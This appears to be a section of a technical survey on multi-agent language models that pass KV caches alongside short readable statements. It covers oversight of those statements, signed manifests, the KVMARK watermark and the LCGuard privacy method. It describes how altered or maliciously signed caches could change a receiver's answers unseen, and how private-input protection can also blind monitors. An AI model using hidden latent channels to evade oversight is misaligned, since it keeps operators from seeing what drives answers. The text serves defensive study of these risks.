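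Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested a design between these two. Several specialist models each read part of the evidence, then send a coordinator a short readable statement and their full KV cache. On 65 HiddenBench problems, Qwen3-4B answered 22 correctly from the caches and 15 from the statements alone. That difference could be due to chance, but on 7,405 HotpotQA questions it scored 45.0% with the caches and 24.4% with the statements alone. The comparison favors the caches because they contain everything the specialists read, while the specialists could write at most 32 tokens. The caches averaged 279 megabytes per HiddenBench problem.

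The statements were a poor basis for oversight. A verifier read them and could exclude specialists from the answer, but its choices were little better than chance. When one specialist per problem was unreliable, the verifier excluded 33 of the 65 unreliable specialists (51%) and 89 of the 188 reliable ones (47%). It also could not detect a problem that existed only in the cache.

An operator could use Andreas and colleagues' definition of meaning to test whether the two messages agree. The operator would ask the receiver the same questions twice, once with only the statement and once with only the cache, and compare the probabilities of its answers. Suppose that with the statement, the receiver gives supplier A 80% and supplier B 20%. If the cache gives 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.007, so the messages agree on this question. If it gives 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.15, so they disagree.

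Such a test needs a control that pairs each statement with the cache from another example. The two should clearly disagree. If they don't, the receiver is probably answering from its own prompt. The operator could also change one fact in the sender's input, as Gazzaev and colleagues did, and check that the statement and the effect of the cache change together.

Agreement on a set of questions does not show that the statement is complete, because the cache may affect answers to questions outside that set. A stricter standard would require the statement alone to predict everything the receiver does, but then the cache would add no information and could only save time. If a hybrid system gains accuracy from its cache, the cache must contain something that the readable message leaves out.

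### Tying a cache to its sender

Anyone who can alter a latent message, or who controls its sender, may be able to change the receiver's answer without changing any text that people see. Brito and Baquero guard against alterations on the way with a signed manifest:

1. The sender computes a digest of the cache, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the cache changes.
2. It puts this digest in a manifest, together with its own identity, the session, the model, a digest of the readable statement, and a description of the cache's format.
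3. It combines the manifest with a secret key to produce an authentication code (HMAC-SHA256).
4. The receiving software recomputes the digests and the code, and rejects the cache if anything differs.

The check rejects a cache from another session and a genuine cache paired with a different statement. In a replay of recorded runs, it accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The evidence that the check catches a change to a single number comes from separate self-tests, because the records described the caches without including their full numbers.

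After a rejection, the system can leave out the affected specialist or use only its readable statement. On HiddenBench, leaving out the specialist gave 22 correct answers out of 65, and using the statement gave 12. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the two options were nearly equal, with 45 and 46 correct answers respectively.

The manifest can't protect against a stolen key, misleading content in an authentic cache, or a compromised sender, which can sign a harmful cache as easily as a good one. It proves that the statement and the cache belong to the same transmission, but not that they agree in meaning. Brito and Baquero also tried to recognize bad caches by their unusual numbers. This caught crude changes but missed those designed to escape notice.

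*KVMARK* puts the protection inside the cache. The software adds a small offset α to selected numbers $v_j$, with signs $\sigma_j$ of +1 or −1 that depend on a secret key and on the input. To check the cache, it multiplies the numbers by the same signs and averages them:

$$\frac1n\sum_j\sigma_j\,(v_j+\sigma_j\alpha)=\alpha+\frac1n\sum_j\sigma_j v_j\approx\alpha$$

The remaining sum is close to zero because the signs are unrelated to the original numbers. Without the right pattern, the result is near zero instead of α.

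The check gave correct results for all 1,500 handoffs tested. It identified all 17 altered layers and flagged none of the other 19. Accuracy on GSM8K was 92.4% with the watermark and 92.0% without it. Because the signs depend on the input, the check rejected 499 of 500 caches reused from other questions.

*KVMARK* is meant to detect the compromised senders that a manifest misses, but it detects only some of them. Each agent holds its own key, so a compromised agent could put a valid watermark on a bad cache. Checking the marks that earlier agents left in the growing cache reveals some of these cases. The check also treats quantization as tampering, so an operator can't compress a cache to fewer bits after marking it.

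### Keeping private input out of the message

An authenticated cache can still reveal more than the receiving agent needs, such as a user's medical history that the sending agent has read. LCGuard, the method by Asif and colleagues, transforms each cache before an agent sends it so that a decoder can't easily recover such input.

Training alternates between two networks. The decoder learns to reconstruct the private input, then the transformation learns to make this harder while still supporting the task:

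$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\psi}\ \big(\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}\big)$$

φ and ψ are the parameters of the transformation and the decoder, $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the decoder's loss, and β sets how much weight privacy gets. The paper has a plus sign before the decoder's loss, which would reward leakage, but its description of the training matches the version above.

Suppose the private fact is that a client has diabetes. A decoder that gives this a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A decoder that gave it a probability of 0.05 without seeing any message would have a loss of 3.0, and a well-protected cache should keep the loss near that level.

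The table gives results, in percent, for chains of Qwen3-4B agents on two privacy benchmarks. "Recovered" is the success rate in recovering private input, and "task" is task accuracy. PrivAct trains agents to respect privacy in their behavior, and ADAPT adds noise.

| Method | PrivacyLens, recovered | PrivacyLens, task | AgentLeak, recovered | AgentLeak, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected cache | 87.1 | 72.0 | 88.0 | 64.0 |
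| PrivAct | 84.5 | 70.0 | 79.0 | 53.1 |
| ADAPT | 33.2 | 42.0 | 41.3 | 33.0 |
| LCGuard, each link separately | 25.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 58.2 |
| LCGuard, all links together | 21.6 | 71.0 | 25.9 | 62.9 |

PrivAct barely helps because it controls what agents do and write, while the leak is in the cache. Adding noise removes useful content along with private content. When trained on all links together, LCGuard lowers task accuracy by about one point and also protects against a decoder that combines several messages. A separate helpfulness score on PrivacyLens falls further, from 0.78 to 0.71.

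Even so, more than a fifth of recovery attempts succeed, and a stronger decoder than those used in training might do better. Results with Gemma-2-9B are similar. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published recovery rates and helpfulness scores are identical on both benchmarks for all five methods, probably because of a copying error. Asif and colleagues tested only agents that exchange text-based caches and left teams with different architectures to future work.

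This kind of protection also makes oversight harder, because a transformation that prevents an intruder from decoding the cache may also prevent a monitor from doing so. An operator could let the monitor read the cache before it is transformed, but the monitor would then also have access to the private input.
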